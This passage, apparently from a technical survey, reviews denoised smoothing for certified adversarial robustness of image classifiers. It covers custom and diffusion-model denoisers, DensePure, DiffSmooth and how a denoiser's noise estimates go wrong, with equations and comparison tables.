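On CIFAR-10, a white-box denoiser came within two to four points of retraining the classifier at these radii. On ImageNet, the gap was 12 points at radius 0.25 and 25 points at radius 1.0. Differences in training may explain part of this. On CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues used three denoiser designs and trained for up to 600 passes over the data on the stability loss. On ImageNet, memory limits restricted them to DnCNN, a plain stack of convolutional layers, which they trained for five passes on squared error and 20 on stability.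 They did not test whether longer training would close the gap.

Losing access to the weights lowered certified accuracy by only two points on ImageNet but by 11 to 21 points on CIFAR-10 at the two smaller radii. Some black-box CIFAR-10 results are also weaker than they look. The system that certified 13% of images at radius 1.0 had a clean accuracy of only 21%. At radius 1.5, black-box certified accuracy was 10%, no better than a constant classifier's. The 7% certified without a denoiser at radius 0.25 doesn't indicate robustness either, because that system's clean accuracy was 10%, the same as guessing.

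The choice of loss mattered in most settings. With white-box access, training from scratch with the stability loss did best on CIFAR-10, and fine-tuning with it beat squared error alone on ImageNet at every noise level. In the black-box CIFAR-10 tests at σ = 0.5, however, squared error did better at small radii. Salman and colleagues point out that a defender interested in those radii would choose a lower σ.

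### Tests on four commercial services

Salman and colleagues tested the four commercial services, whose models are secret, on 100 random images from the ImageNet validation set. They sent each service 100 copies of each image, with noise added and then removed by a denoiser. Each denoiser therefore required about 10,000 queries per service. They took the top label from the list of labels and confidence scores that each service returned as its prediction.

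At σ = 0.25, both kinds of denoiser gave higher certified accuracy on all four services than sending the noisy copies without denoising. The fine-tuned denoisers generally did best, even though their surrogates were ImageNet ResNets with no known connection to the services. These results are stronger evidence of transfer than the tests between ResNets. However, the comparison between the two kinds of denoiser slightly favours fine-tuning, because for each service Salman and colleagues plotted the best of three fine-tuned denoisers against a single denoiser trained on squared error. With only 100 images, a difference of a few points could also be chance.

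Using only 100 copies per image also limited the radii to about 0.37. Salman and colleagues chose 100 to save money, and certified accuracy on Microsoft's Azure service rose when they used 1,000. A customer who wanted certificates routinely would pay for at least 100 queries per image, and for many more at larger radii.

### Training by queries alone

Surrogates require the defender to know roughly what kind of model is behind the service and what it was trained to do. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *How to Robustify Black-Box ML Models?*, argue that this is often unrealistic, for instance with medical models. They replaced the missing gradient with an estimate from queries, a technique called zeroth-order optimisation. The defender moves the denoised image $z$ a small distance μ in $q$ random directions $u_i$ and measures how the loss ℓ changes:

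$$\hat{\nabla}\ell(z) = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q}\frac{d}{\mu}\big[\ell(z+\mu u_i) - \ell(z)\big]\,u_i.$$

The service must return confidence scores for this to work, because a tiny change to an image hardly ever changes the top label.

The variance of the estimate grows with $d/q$, where $d$ is the number of values in the image (3,072 for CIFAR-10). With $q = 192$ queries per estimate, the resulting denoiser certified 19.2% of images at radius 0.25, compared with 51.7% for a white-box denoiser in the same experiments.

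Zhang and colleagues solved most of this problem with an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which the first compresses an image into 192 numbers and the second reconstructs the image from them. They placed it between the denoiser and the classifier and treated the second network as part of the black box. The defender then has to estimate the gradient for only the 192 numbers, and 192 queries are enough to vary each one separately. Certified accuracy at radius 0.25 rose to 54.9%. This exceeds the white-box figure without the autoencoder only because the autoencoder itself improves accuracy. With white-box access and the same autoencoder, certified accuracy was 59.1%.

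The method needs about 193 queries per training image on each pass. That comes to nearly 10 million queries per pass for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, and nearly six billion over the 600 passes that Zhang and colleagues ran. At 29 minutes per pass on one GPU, training takes about 12 days. Sending that many queries to a paid service would be far too expensive, so the method suits cases where the owner of a private model lets a defender query it freely but will not reveal its weights.

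Larger images are harder to compress. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues reduced each image to 1,152 numbers, about 130 times fewer than in the original. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 68.9% for an ordinary white-box denoiser, 53.6% when the autoencoder was added, and 43.1% when queries also replaced white-box access. The compression therefore lowered accuracy more than the estimated gradients did.

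Verma, Subramanyam and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Zeroth-order Black-Box Defense with Robust UNet Denoiser*, blamed the denoiser's design. They replaced DnCNN with a U-Net, a network with shortcuts that carry fine detail past its compressed middle layers, and added loss terms that bring the classifier's outputs on denoised images closer to those on clean ones. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.25, they report certified accuracy of 58.9% without an autoencoder and 61.3% with one, which is slightly above the 61.2% they give for a classifier trained on noise. Some of their results are hard to explain, so these gains need independent confirmation. For example, more queries should improve the gradient estimate, but going from 100 to 192 lowered certified accuracy at radius 0.75 from 27.8% to 21.9% for the version without an autoencoder.

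### When to train a custom denoiser

For ordinary photographs, most defenders now start from a pretrained diffusion model, which *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) calls an ideal choice of denoiser. Training a new denoiser still makes sense for images unlike those any available diffusion model was trained on, such as some medical scans. It can also help when computing time is short, because the denoiser has to process every noisy copy and a small convolutional network runs much faster than a diffusion model.

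A custom denoiser is also useful when the protected model does not output a class. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) protects image encoders, the parts of multimodal language models that turn a picture into a list of numbers called features. It leaves the encoder unchanged, puts a small trained denoiser before it, and adds a second small network after it to refine the features. The certificate guarantees that, inside the radius, the averaged features of an attacked image have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the clean image's features. Reconstruction error alone would be a poor training goal here too, because the guarantee depends on how much the noise changes the features.

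The choice of loss depends on what the defender can access. If the defender has the classifier's weights, or a surrogate trained for a similar task, fine-tuning the denoiser on stability is usually worth the extra hours. A defender with neither can still train with squared error, which improved certified accuracy on all four commercial services without any information about their models.

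## Using a pretrained diffusion model as the denoiser

Salman and colleagues trained a separate denoiser for each noise level. In *Provable Defense by Denoised Smoothing with Learned Score Function*, Lee (2021) replaced these with a single network that takes the noise level as an input. A year later, Carlini and colleagues avoided training a denoiser by using published diffusion models, a method they called diffusion denoised smoothing.

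### Lee's score network

Lee's network estimates the score of a noisy image, which is the direction in which its values would have to change to make it a more probable noisy image. If $y$ is the noisy image and $p_\sigma$ is the density of images after the defender has added noise at level σ, the score is the gradient $\nabla \log p_\sigma(y)$. The denoiser with the smallest possible mean squared error is

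$$\hat{x}(y) = y + \sigma^2\, \nabla \log p_\sigma(y).$$

Lee traces this formula to a 1956 work by Herbert Robbins. *Provable Robust Classification via Learned Smoothed Densities* (Saremi and Srivastava, 2020) had already based robust classification on this kind of estimate of the clean image.

Lee placed the network in front of the same kinds of classifier that Salman and colleagues had used, a ResNet-50 for ImageNet and a ResNet-110 for CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, certified accuracy rose from 33% to 41% at radius 0.5 and from 14% to 24% at radius 1.0, although Lee's training never involved the classifier. On CIFAR-10, it rose by four points at radius 0.25, did not change at 1.0, and fell from 13% to 6% at 1.5.

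The same network could also handle Laplace and uniform noise, which give certificates for the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. The one-step formula holds only for Gaussian noise, so for the other kinds Lee started from the noisy image and took many small steps towards more probable images while staying close to the starting point.

### Matching the two kinds of noise

The defender's noisy image is $y = x + \delta$, but a diffusion model expects $x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\, \varepsilon$, in which the picture itself is fainter than the original. (Most papers write $\bar\alpha_t$ for the quantity that appeared earlier as $\alpha_t$. The bar also distinguishes it from the error probability α in CERTIFY.)

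Multiplying the defender's image by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ gives

$$\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, y = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x + \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, \delta.$$

The picture now has the strength the model expects. Its noise has variance $\bar\alpha_t \sigma^2$, and the model expects $1-\bar\alpha_t$. The two agree when

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \bar\alpha_t = \frac{1}{1+\sigma^2}.$$

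Since $\bar\alpha_t$ falls as $t$ grows, the ratio on the left rises, so a program can count up from $t = 0$ until the ratio reaches σ². Timesteps are whole numbers, so the match is usually slightly off. This may slightly reduce accuracy, but it cannot make a certificate false.

### Converting pixel scales

Published radii usually refer to pixel values between 0 and 1, but these diffusion models work with values between −1 and 1. Converting a value $x$ to $2x-1$ doubles every difference between two images, including the noise. A noise level of σ = 0.5 becomes 1.0 on the model's scale, which requires $\bar\alpha_t = 1/(1+1) = 0.5$. Similarly, σ = 0.25 requires $\bar\alpha_t = 0.8$ and σ = 1.0 requires $\bar\alpha_t = 0.2$.

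Carlini and colleagues compute the radius on the model's scale and then halve it. For an image with $p_A$ = 0.99 at σ = 0.5, the radius is 1.0 × 2.33 = 2.33 on the model's scale, or 1.16 after halving. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DiffSmooth*, keep the noise and the radius on the 0-to-1 scale, so their radius needs no halving. They convert only around the call to the denoiser. They look up the timestep with 2σ, feed the model $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,(2y-1)$, and convert the result back by adding 1 and dividing by 2.

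Only some mistakes in this conversion invalidate the certificates. A defender who works on the model's scale and forgets to halve the radius publishes radii twice as large as the proof supports. A defender who looks up the timestep with σ when the code needs 2σ gets $\bar\alpha_t$ = 0.8 at σ = 0.5, where the right value is 0.5. The denoiser is then set for half the noise that is present and leaves much of it in the image. Accuracy falls, but any certificate the system still issues is valid.

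### The one-shot formula

Given the scaled image and the timestep, the diffusion model returns $\varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$, its prediction of the standard Gaussian noise ε. Solving the noise equation for the clean image gives

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

When $y$ and σ are both on the model's scale, this reduces to $\hat{x} = y - \sigma\,\varepsilon_\theta$, so the defender subtracts the predicted noise. This is equivalent to Lee's formula, because an ideal noise prediction equals the score multiplied by −σ.

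For example, with σ = 0.5, a pixel value of 0.70 on the 0-to-1 scale and a noise draw of +0.30 give a noisy value of 1.00. On the model's scale, the clean value is 0.40, the noise is 0.60, and the noisy value is still 1.00. Multiplying this noisy value by √0.5 gives an input of 0.707. If the network predicts noise of 0.50, the formula returns 0.50, or 0.75 on the original scale. The denoiser has then removed 0.25 of the 0.30 that the defender added, and the remaining 0.05 goes to the classifier.

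Many different clean images could have led to the same noisy one. A network trained on squared error learns to predict their average, weighted by probability. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for diffusion models, the distance between the one-shot image and this average is at most a constant times the training loss at the timestep used. Averaging many plausible images loses the fine detail on which they differ, so one-shot images look blurred at high noise levels.

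### One step or many

Diffusion models normally generate images in hundreds or thousands of steps. At each step the model estimates the clean image, then blends that estimate with the current noisy image and some fresh noise to produce a slightly less noisy one. When generating images from scratch, this gives sharper results than a single step.

Carlini and colleagues found that standard classifiers did better on images denoised in one step than on images from the full multi-step process. They reason that the model has all the available information about the original at the first step, and that adding fresh noise can only destroy some of it. The model then has to fill in the missing details, which amounts to doing part of the classification. In their examples at σ = 1.0, one-step images were blurred but mostly faithful, while the full process produced realistic images with invented details,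 sometimes of a different object.

Their later experiments suggest that the randomness did more harm than the number of steps. They tried EDM, a deterministic sampler that moves from the noisy image to a clean one in 18 steps without adding fresh noise. The table gives the accuracy on the denoised images of two off-the-shelf CIFAR-10 classifiers: a Wide-ResNet, which is a convolutional network trained only on CIFAR-10, and a ViT (vision transformer) pretrained on a much larger collection.

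| Classifier and denoising | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet, one shot | 81.3% | 64.0% | 35.8% |
| Wide-ResNet, EDM sampler | 85.0% | 73.0% | 53.8% |
| ViT, one shot | 84.9% | 71.6% | 50.8% |
| ViT, EDM sampler | 86.1% | 73.1% | 54.0% |

The EDM sampler did better in every case, by 18 points for the Wide-ResNet at σ = 1.0. Like the one-shot method, it computes its output from the noisy image alone, so it cannot add information about the original. Its sharper images are probably more like the classifier's training photographs, and the ViT had less to gain because it handles blurred images better. The information argument therefore explains why repeated random noise hurts, but it does not predict which image a fixed classifier will recognise.

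EDM also runs the diffusion model, the largest part of the computation, 35 times for each noisy copy instead of once. Carlini and colleagues tested EDM only for accuracy and computed all their certificates with one-shot denoising.

### Why diffusion models beat single-purpose denoisers

A diffusion model used for one-shot denoising does the same job as Salman and colleagues' denoisers, but does it better. To find out why, Carlini and colleagues trained seven diffusion models on CIFAR-10, varying only the range of noise levels used in training. They then measured how well the ViT classified the denoised images.

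| Noise levels in training | Tested at σ = 0.25 | At σ = 0.5 | At σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the level of the test | 79.0% | 60.1% | 35.5% |
| 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 | 81.6% | 68.1% | 43.0% |
| Everything from 0 to 1.0 | 84.0% | 71.6% | 46.0% |
| The full range of a normal diffusion model | 85.5% | 72.3% | 44.8% |

Training the denoiser on several noise levels improved accuracy, even though the defender uses it at only one. At σ = 0.5, accuracy was eight points higher with a denoiser trained on all three levels than with one trained only on σ = 0.5. Adding very high noise levels to the training raised accuracy slightly at σ = 0.25 and 0.5 but lowered it by about a point at σ = 1.0. Denoisers trained on a single level worked poorly at other levels. The one trained only on σ = 0.25 gave 16% accuracy at σ = 0.5.

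The experiment kept the network design constant, so it isolates the effect of the training range. The published diffusion models were also much larger than Salman and colleagues' denoisers, and the experiment does not measure how much the extra size helped.

### Certified accuracy with off-the-shelf models

For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model with 552 million parameters and a BEiT-large classifier, a transformer with 305 million parameters. They drew 10,000 noisy copies of each of 1,000 test images. For CIFAR-10, they used a diffusion model with 50 million parameters and a ViT classifier with 87 million, and drew 100,000 noisy copies of every test image. Both classifiers were pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000 classes.

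The table compares their certified accuracy with the best earlier result they list at each radius. The earlier methods all trained the classifier itself to handle noisy images. Both columns show the best accuracy across several noise levels.

| Dataset and radius | Diffusion model with off-the-shelf classifier | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 71.1% | 57.0% |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 54.3% | 44.6% |
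| ImageNet, 1.5 | 38.1% | 39.8% |
| ImageNet, 2.0 | 29.5% | 30.4% |
| ImageNet, 3.0 | 13.1% | 23.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 76.7% | 74.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 63.0% | 63.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.75 | 45.3% | 52.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 32.1% | 39.8% |

Carlini and colleagues' figures show the best results on ImageNet only up to radius 1.0, not up to 2.0 as they claim. An ensemble method called DRT did slightly better at 1.5 and 2.0 and ten points better at 3.0. On CIFAR-10, the off-the-shelf system led only at radius 0.25, although fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images added about three points at each radius.

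The smaller number of copies on ImageNet explains little of the deficit at radius 3.0. When Zhang and colleagues certified Cohen and colleagues' network with 10,000 copies per image, it scored 10.4% at that radius, compared with the published 12%. Carlini and colleagues suspect that at σ = 1.0, the noise level needed for such radii, the diffusion model sometimes fills in content from another class.

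### How much of the gain came from the classifier

The earlier ImageNet systems mostly used a ResNet-50, which is far less accurate than BEiT even on clean photographs, so the comparison above mixes the effects of a better denoiser and a better classifier. Zhang and colleagues separated these effects by running one-shot denoising with a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-110. They also fine-tuned BEiT on noisy images and certified it without a denoiser.

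In the table, "ResNet" means a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, and "large" means BEiT on ImageNet and the ViT on CIFAR-10.

| Denoiser | Classifier | ImageNet, 0.5 | ImageNet, 1.0 | CIFAR-10, 0.25 | CIFAR-10, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salman and colleagues' | ResNet | 33% | 14% | 56% | 19% |
| Lee's | ResNet | 41% | 24% | 60% | 19% |
| Diffusion model | ResNet | 49.0% | 33.0% | 62.0% | 25.0% |
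| Diffusion model | Large | 71.1% | 54.3% | 76.7% | 32.1% |
| None | ResNet trained on noise | 48.6% | 37.0% | 60.0% | 23.0% |
| None | Large, trained on noise | 70.2% | 51.8% | – | – |

At radius 0.5 on ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues' system had a certified accuracy 38 points higher than Salman and colleagues'. The diffusion model added 16 points and the BEiT classifier added 22. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.25, the diffusion model added 6 points and the classifier added 15. These shares might differ if the classifier were changed first. Zhang and colleagues tested only 500 images, so differences of two or three points could be chance.

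The last two rows further weaken the case for the denoiser. With BEiT as the classifier, training on noise did about as well as denoising at radius 0.5, so the 14-point lead over earlier methods at that radius came mainly from BEiT. With a ResNet-50, one-shot denoising reached 49.0%, while the best specialised training of the same network had reached 57.0%. At radius 3.0, the BEiT trained on noise certified 17.0% of images, against 13.1% for the off-the-shelf denoiser and classifier.

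In a similar check on CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues replaced the ViT with the Wide-ResNet trained only on CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy fell by about six points, to 70.6% at radius 0.25 and 26.1% at 1.0. The two classifiers differ in both design and training data, so this check does not show which mattered more.

A defender with a pretrained diffusion model can switch to any newer classifier, or any other σ, without training anything. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, fine-tuned BEiT for 30 passes over the data, with a separate model for each noise level.

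### DensePure: many random denoisings and a vote

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *DensePure*, went back to many-step denoising and found a use for its randomness. Starting from the same noisy copy, each random run of the diffusion model ends at a different clean image. They proved that an ideal model would draw the image $x$ with a density proportional to

$$p(x)\,\exp\left(-\frac{\|x-y\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

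where $p(x)$ is the density of real images. Images that are common in the data and close to the noisy copy $y$ come up most often. A one-shot denoiser returns the average of this distribution, which may be a blurred mixture of several objects. DensePure draws from it repeatedly and asks which class comes up most.

1. Add Gaussian noise to the image and find the matching timestep.
2. Denoise the noisy copy with random steps. To save time, take only 10 steps, spread evenly over the timesteps that remain.
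3. Repeat step 2 with fresh randomness until there are 40 denoised versions of the same noisy copy.
4. Classify all 40. The most common class becomes the single vote for that noisy copy.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 for every noisy copy, then certify as usual.

The certificate needs no change, since the 40 denoisings and the inner vote simply become part of the base classifier.

The inner vote raises $p_A$ by making the leading class win more often. If a random denoising gives the right class 60% of the time and one wrong class otherwise, a vote over 40 denoisings returns the right class about 90% of the time. When the right class is behind, the vote returns it less often than a single denoising would.

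Xiao and colleagues compared DensePure with their own re-run of the one-shot method on 500 images, using the same diffusion models and classifiers.

| Method | ImageNet, 0.5 | ImageNet, 1.0 | ImageNet, 2.0 | ImageNet, 3.0 | CIFAR-10, 0.25 | CIFAR-10, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shot, re-run | 74.0% | 59.8% | 31.0% | 19.0% | 73.8% | 31.0% |
| DensePure | 77.8% | 67.0% | 42.2% | 25.8% | 76.6% | 37.4% |

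The gains were mostly larger at larger radii, with 11 points on ImageNet at radius 2.0. The re-run's ImageNet results were well above the published ones. At radius 1.5, the re-run certified 47.0% of images, where Carlini and colleagues had reported 38.1%. A different choice of test images is unlikely to explain a gap that wide. DensePure certified 54.6% at that radius, so comparing it with the published figure instead of the re-run would roughly double its apparent gain.

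With smaller classifiers DensePure helped more. It added 13 points at radius 0.75 for Wide-ResNets on both datasets, with σ = 0.25.

Varying the number of steps also resolved the disagreement over one-shot denoising. More steps lowered certified accuracy without the inner vote, in line with Carlini and colleagues' finding, but raised it with the vote. Xiao and colleagues suggest that extra steps improve each picture's quality but make any single run more likely to end in the wrong class, an error the vote then corrects.

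DensePure needs a great deal of computation because each vote requires 40 × 10 = 400 passes through the diffusion model. Zhang and colleagues measured 553 seconds for 10,000 one-shot denoisings of an ImageNet picture on one NVIDIA RTX A6000. At that speed, DensePure would need about 61 hours to certify one image at one noise level, and about three and a half years for the 500 test images. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge how much computation this takes and suggest a lighter version with 2 steps and 10 runs, which would take about three hours per image. The lighter version still beat the one-shot method with the smaller ImageNet classifiers they tried.

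They also describe the region in which an idealised purifier, one that always returns the most probable clean image, returns an image of the right class. This region is a union of convex pieces around all the images of that class, so it can extend much farther than a ball around one image. They do not use this region in the certificates, which are ordinary Euclidean balls computed from the votes.

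### DiffSmooth: a little noise after denoising

Zhang and colleagues needed 564 seconds to certify an ImageNet picture with a ResNet-50, of which denoising took 553 and classification 11. DiffSmooth therefore denoises each noisy copy only once and uses its extra computation for classification.

1. Add Gaussian noise at level σ to the image.
2. Denoise the noisy copy once with the one-shot formula.
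3. Make 21 copies of the denoised image and add fresh Gaussian noise to each, at a level σ′ no higher than σ.
4. Run a classifier trained on noisy images on all 21 and average its confidence scores. The class with the highest average gets the vote for that noisy copy.
5. Repeat for every noisy copy, then certify with σ as usual.

Only the noise in step 1 appears in the radius formula. The noise in step 3 is part of the base classifier, so it can increase the radius only by making the votes more consistent.

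A classifier trained on noisy images does badly on some denoised images, so adding noise after denoising can help. At radius 0.5 on ImageNet, one-shot denoising followed directly by noise-trained ResNet-50s certified at most 40.6% of images, fewer than with an ordinary ResNet-50. With the extra noise, certified accuracy rose to 59.2%.

The denoiser is just as necessary. Zhang and colleagues also applied step 3 directly to the noisy image, so noise was added twice. On ImageNet with both noise levels at 0.5, certified accuracy at radius 0 fell from 56.8% to 2.2%.

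With BEiT fine-tuned on noisy images, DiffSmooth reached a certified accuracy of 77.2% at radius 0.5, 63.2% at 1.0, 37.6% at 2.0 and 24.8% at 3.0. The same kind of BEiT without a denoiser had reached 70.2%, 51.8%, 32.0% and 17.0%. On CIFAR-10, the best ResNet-110 used with DiffSmooth, trained with extra unlabelled images, reached 76.2% at radius 0.25 and 43.6% at 1.0.

The best σ′ depends on the classifier. For networks trained on plain noise, a σ′ close to σ worked best at large radii. For SmoothAdv, which also trains the network on adversarial perturbations, the best σ′ was about half of σ. Zhang and colleagues report results for the best combination of σ and σ′ at each radius, chosen on the test images, so a defender who has to fix both in advance should expect slightly lower certified accuracy.

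The 21 classifications raised the time per ImageNet picture from 564 to 776 seconds with a ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, where the denoiser is smaller, the time rose from 97 to 240 seconds. DiffSmooth can also save time. In one test, Zhang and colleagues drew only 2,000 noisy copies of each ImageNet picture and classified each five times, for a total of 10,000 classifications. BEiT still certified 75.6% of pictures at radius 0.5 and 60.0% at 1.0, more than Carlini and colleagues' system. Zhang and colleagues describe this as the same amount of computation, but it needs only a fifth of the denoising, or about 110 seconds. The drawback is a smaller maximum radius, since 2,000 votes cannot certify one above about 2.7σ.

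Zhang and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why denoising helps. Under this theorem, the full random process ends, with high probability, within a certain distance of the original image. That distance is the sum of three terms, and the first alone equals the distance from the noisy image to the original. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that the denoised image is farther from the original than the noisy one was, so the case for DiffSmooth rests on the experiments.

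DensePure and DiffSmooth achieve similar certified accuracy with BEiT. DensePure leads by less than a point at radius 0.5 and by about five points at radius 2.0, but its one-shot baseline also scored higher, so part of that lead may come from differences in the test. A defender who can fine-tune the classifier has little reason to run 400 denoising passes per vote when DiffSmooth needs one. If the classifier has to stay fixed, the defender can't use DiffSmooth and has to choose between one-shot denoising and as many extra passes as their compute allows.

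## How the estimate of the added noise goes wrong

The one-shot formula subtracts a prediction of the noise, so any mistake in the prediction stays in the picture that the classifier receives. Hedayatnia and colleagues show this by putting the diffusion model's equation for the noisy image into the formula. The clean image $x$ comes out whole, and the two noise terms combine:

$$\hat{x} = x + \sqrt{\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}}\,\big(\varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta\big) = x + \sigma\,\big(\varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta\big).$$

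The second step uses the matching condition for the timestep to show that the denoised image equals the clean image plus σ times the difference between the true noise and the estimated noise. This follows from algebra alone, so it holds however accurate the network is, and on either pixel scale as long as σ and the image use the same one.

Hedayatnia and colleagues call the difference between the estimated and the added noise "misestimation". If the denoiser overestimates the noise, it removes image content as well, and if it underestimates the noise, it leaves some in the image. Both errors usually occur in different parts of the same image, so the direction of the error cannot be inferred from its size.

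### Why even an ideal denoiser is biased

The ideal one-shot image is an average of many possible clean images, so its errors cancel out across all of them. But the estimate for any particular photograph is biased towards what is typical of other photographs.

A single component of an image shows the size of this bias. A component here means a weighted sum of pixel values whose squared weights add up to one, such as eight times the average brightness of an 8-by-8 block. The added noise $n$ then has standard deviation σ in every component. Suppose the clean value $x$ follows a bell curve across images, with mean zero and variance $s^2$. Given the noisy value $y = x + n$, the average clean value is

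$$\hat{x} = (1-k)\,y, \qquad k = \frac{\sigma^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}.$$

The denoiser removes $ky = kx + kn$. It takes the same share of the detail as of the noise, because it receives only their sum. The remaining error is

$$\hat{x} - x = -kx + (1-k)\,n,$$

where the first term is lost content and the second is leftover noise. The table gives both for σ = 0.5.

| Component | $s$ | Content removed | Noise left | Typical size of lost content | Typical size of leftover noise |
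|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine texture | 0.1 | 96% | 4% | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Medium detail | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Coarse structure | 1.0 | 20% | 80% | 0.20 | 0.40 |

In fine texture, the denoiser's error is nearly all overestimation of the noise, which removes real content from the photograph. In coarse structure, the error is mostly underestimation, which leaves some noise behind. The same content is lost from every noisy copy, so drawing more copies does not recover it. For example, a texture component with the value 0.1 averages 0.004 after denoising, however many copies the defender draws. This loss can shift all the classifier's votes in the same direction, whereas leftover noise differs from copy to copy and scatters them.

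Real photographs do not follow bell curves, and a real network does better than this formula because it uses context. For example, a strong edge that continues across many pixels is easy to distinguish from noise. But some uncertainty always remains, so some of this bias remains too.

### Why the estimate has less energy than the noise

The energy of a signal is its squared norm. In the example, the noise has an average energy of σ² per component, and the noise estimate has $k^2(s^2+\sigma^2) = k\sigma^2$, which is 96% of the true energy in fine texture and 20% in coarse structure. The ideal estimate therefore has too little energy everywhere, even in fine texture, where it includes nearly all the image content.

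This holds for any kind of image. The ideal noise estimate $\hat{n}$ is the average of all the noise patterns that could explain the noisy image, and averaging different patterns shrinks them. If δ is the noise actually added,

$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat{n}\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|\delta\|^2 - \mathbb{E}\|\hat{n}-\delta\|^2,$$

so the missing energy equals the mean squared error exactly.

The denoised image loses energy for the same reason, as Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Elucidating the SNR-t Bias of Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. Ning, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Elucidating the Exposure Bias in Diffusion Models*, use a simpler model in which the denoised image is the clean image plus independent noise, which would give it more energy than the original. Yu and colleagues therefore reject that model and multiply the clean image by a factor of at most one before adding noise. In the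 worked example, that factor is $1-k$.

In *Frequency Regulation for Exposure Bias Mitigation in Diffusion Models*, Yu and Zhan (2025) split images into bands of coarse structure and fine detail and found that the denoised images had less energy than the originals in both bands at every timestep. Describing this loss with a single factor for the whole image is a simplification, because different components lose different shares of their energy.

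A defender therefore cannot conclude that a denoiser removes too little noise just because the removed part has a smaller norm than the noise. A better check is to find the factor λ by which the estimate should be multiplied to bring it as close as possible to the true noise:

$$\lambda = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\hat{n}\cdot\delta]}{\mathbb{E}\|\hat{n}\|^2}.$$

The defender generated the noise δ, so computing λ takes only a set of clean test images. An ideal denoiser has a λ of 1, although its estimates are still imperfect. A value below 1 means the denoiser removes too much on average, and a value above 1 means it removes too little. Computing λ separately for coarse and fine components is useful because opposite errors can cancel in the total.

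### Detail that disappears with the noise

Image-processing researchers call what a denoiser removes from an image "method noise" and inspect it. If the denoiser removed only Gaussian noise, the method noise would look like television static. Outlines or textures in it are image content, so they are a sign that the denoiser overestimated the noise.

At the noise levels used in denoised smoothing, the added noise hides most of this structure in a single copy. Averaging what the denoiser removes from many noisy copies of the same photograph makes the structure visible. With 10,000 copies at σ = 0.5, the added noise averages out to only about 0.005 per pixel value, leaving the content that the denoiser removes consistently. Certification already produces this many copies, so the check needs almost no extra computation.

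Some structure will always appear, since even the ideal denoiser in the example removes 96% of fine texture. Whether the loss matters depends on the classifier. A defender can test this by giving the classifier the average of all the denoised copies, in which the leftover noise has mostly cancelled. If the classifier mislabels this average, the cause is probably the consistent loss of content. If it labels the average correctly but mislabels many single copies, the cause is more likely something that varies between copies.

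The defender can detect underestimation by comparing each denoised copy with the noise added before denoising. Any correlation between them comes from noise that the denoiser left behind. Even an ideal denoiser leaves some, so the correlation is useful for comparing denoisers at the same σ.

### A wrong noise level or pixel scale

Yu and colleagues kept the timestep fixed and gave the network 2,000 CIFAR-10 images with varying amounts of noise. The network's noise prediction had a larger norm than usual when an image had more noise than the timestep implied, and a smaller norm when it had less.

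In denoised smoothing, the larger predictions that Yu and colleagues describe as overestimates can still be too small. For the medium detail in the table, with $s$ = 0.5 and noise at σ = 0.5, the right share to remove is 50%. A denoiser set for σ = 0.25 removes only 20%. The removed part has 60% more energy than this denoiser normally produces, because the input is noisier than the denoiser is set for. Yet 80% of the noise stays in the image, and λ is 2.5. A denoiser set for σ = 1.0 removes too much, taking out 80% of the detail. In both cases the mean squared error is 36% above the minimum.

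Real networks can fail much more sharply. When Carlini and colleagues restricted the noise levels in training, the denoiser trained only on σ = 0.5 gave 14.5% accuracy at σ = 0.25, and the one trained only on σ = 0.25 gave 16% at σ = 0.5. Denoising too strongly did about as much damage as denoising too weakly. Training on every level from 0 to 0.25 did not help at σ = 0.5, where accuracy was again 14.5%.

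*Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks* (2019) offers one explanation for such failures. For any given input, the networks it studies multiply the image by a matrix and add a constant image. At noise levels outside the training range, the constant grew dramatically and the networks underestimated the noise, removing significantly less than had been added. The paper suggests that this is a form of overfitting.

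Even a mismatch within the usual range of noise levels can leave avoidable error. In *Optimal Combination of Image Denoisers* (2017), the denoisers had noise-level settings of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 on a 256-level pixel scale. When the actual noise level was 15, halfway between two settings, adding a network after the denoisers improved the result significantly.

Confusing the two pixel scales when looking up the timestep also makes the denoiser too weak or too strong. Forgetting to multiply the noisy image by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ distorts the output even when the noise prediction is perfect. At σ = 1.0 on the model's scale, the denoised image would have 41% too much contrast and still contain 41% of the noise.

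The defender can catch all of these errors by denoising some clean test images at the calculated timestep and at several timesteps on either side. The squared error should be lowest at or very near the calculated timestep. If it is lowest elsewhere, either the noise or the conversion is probably wrong.

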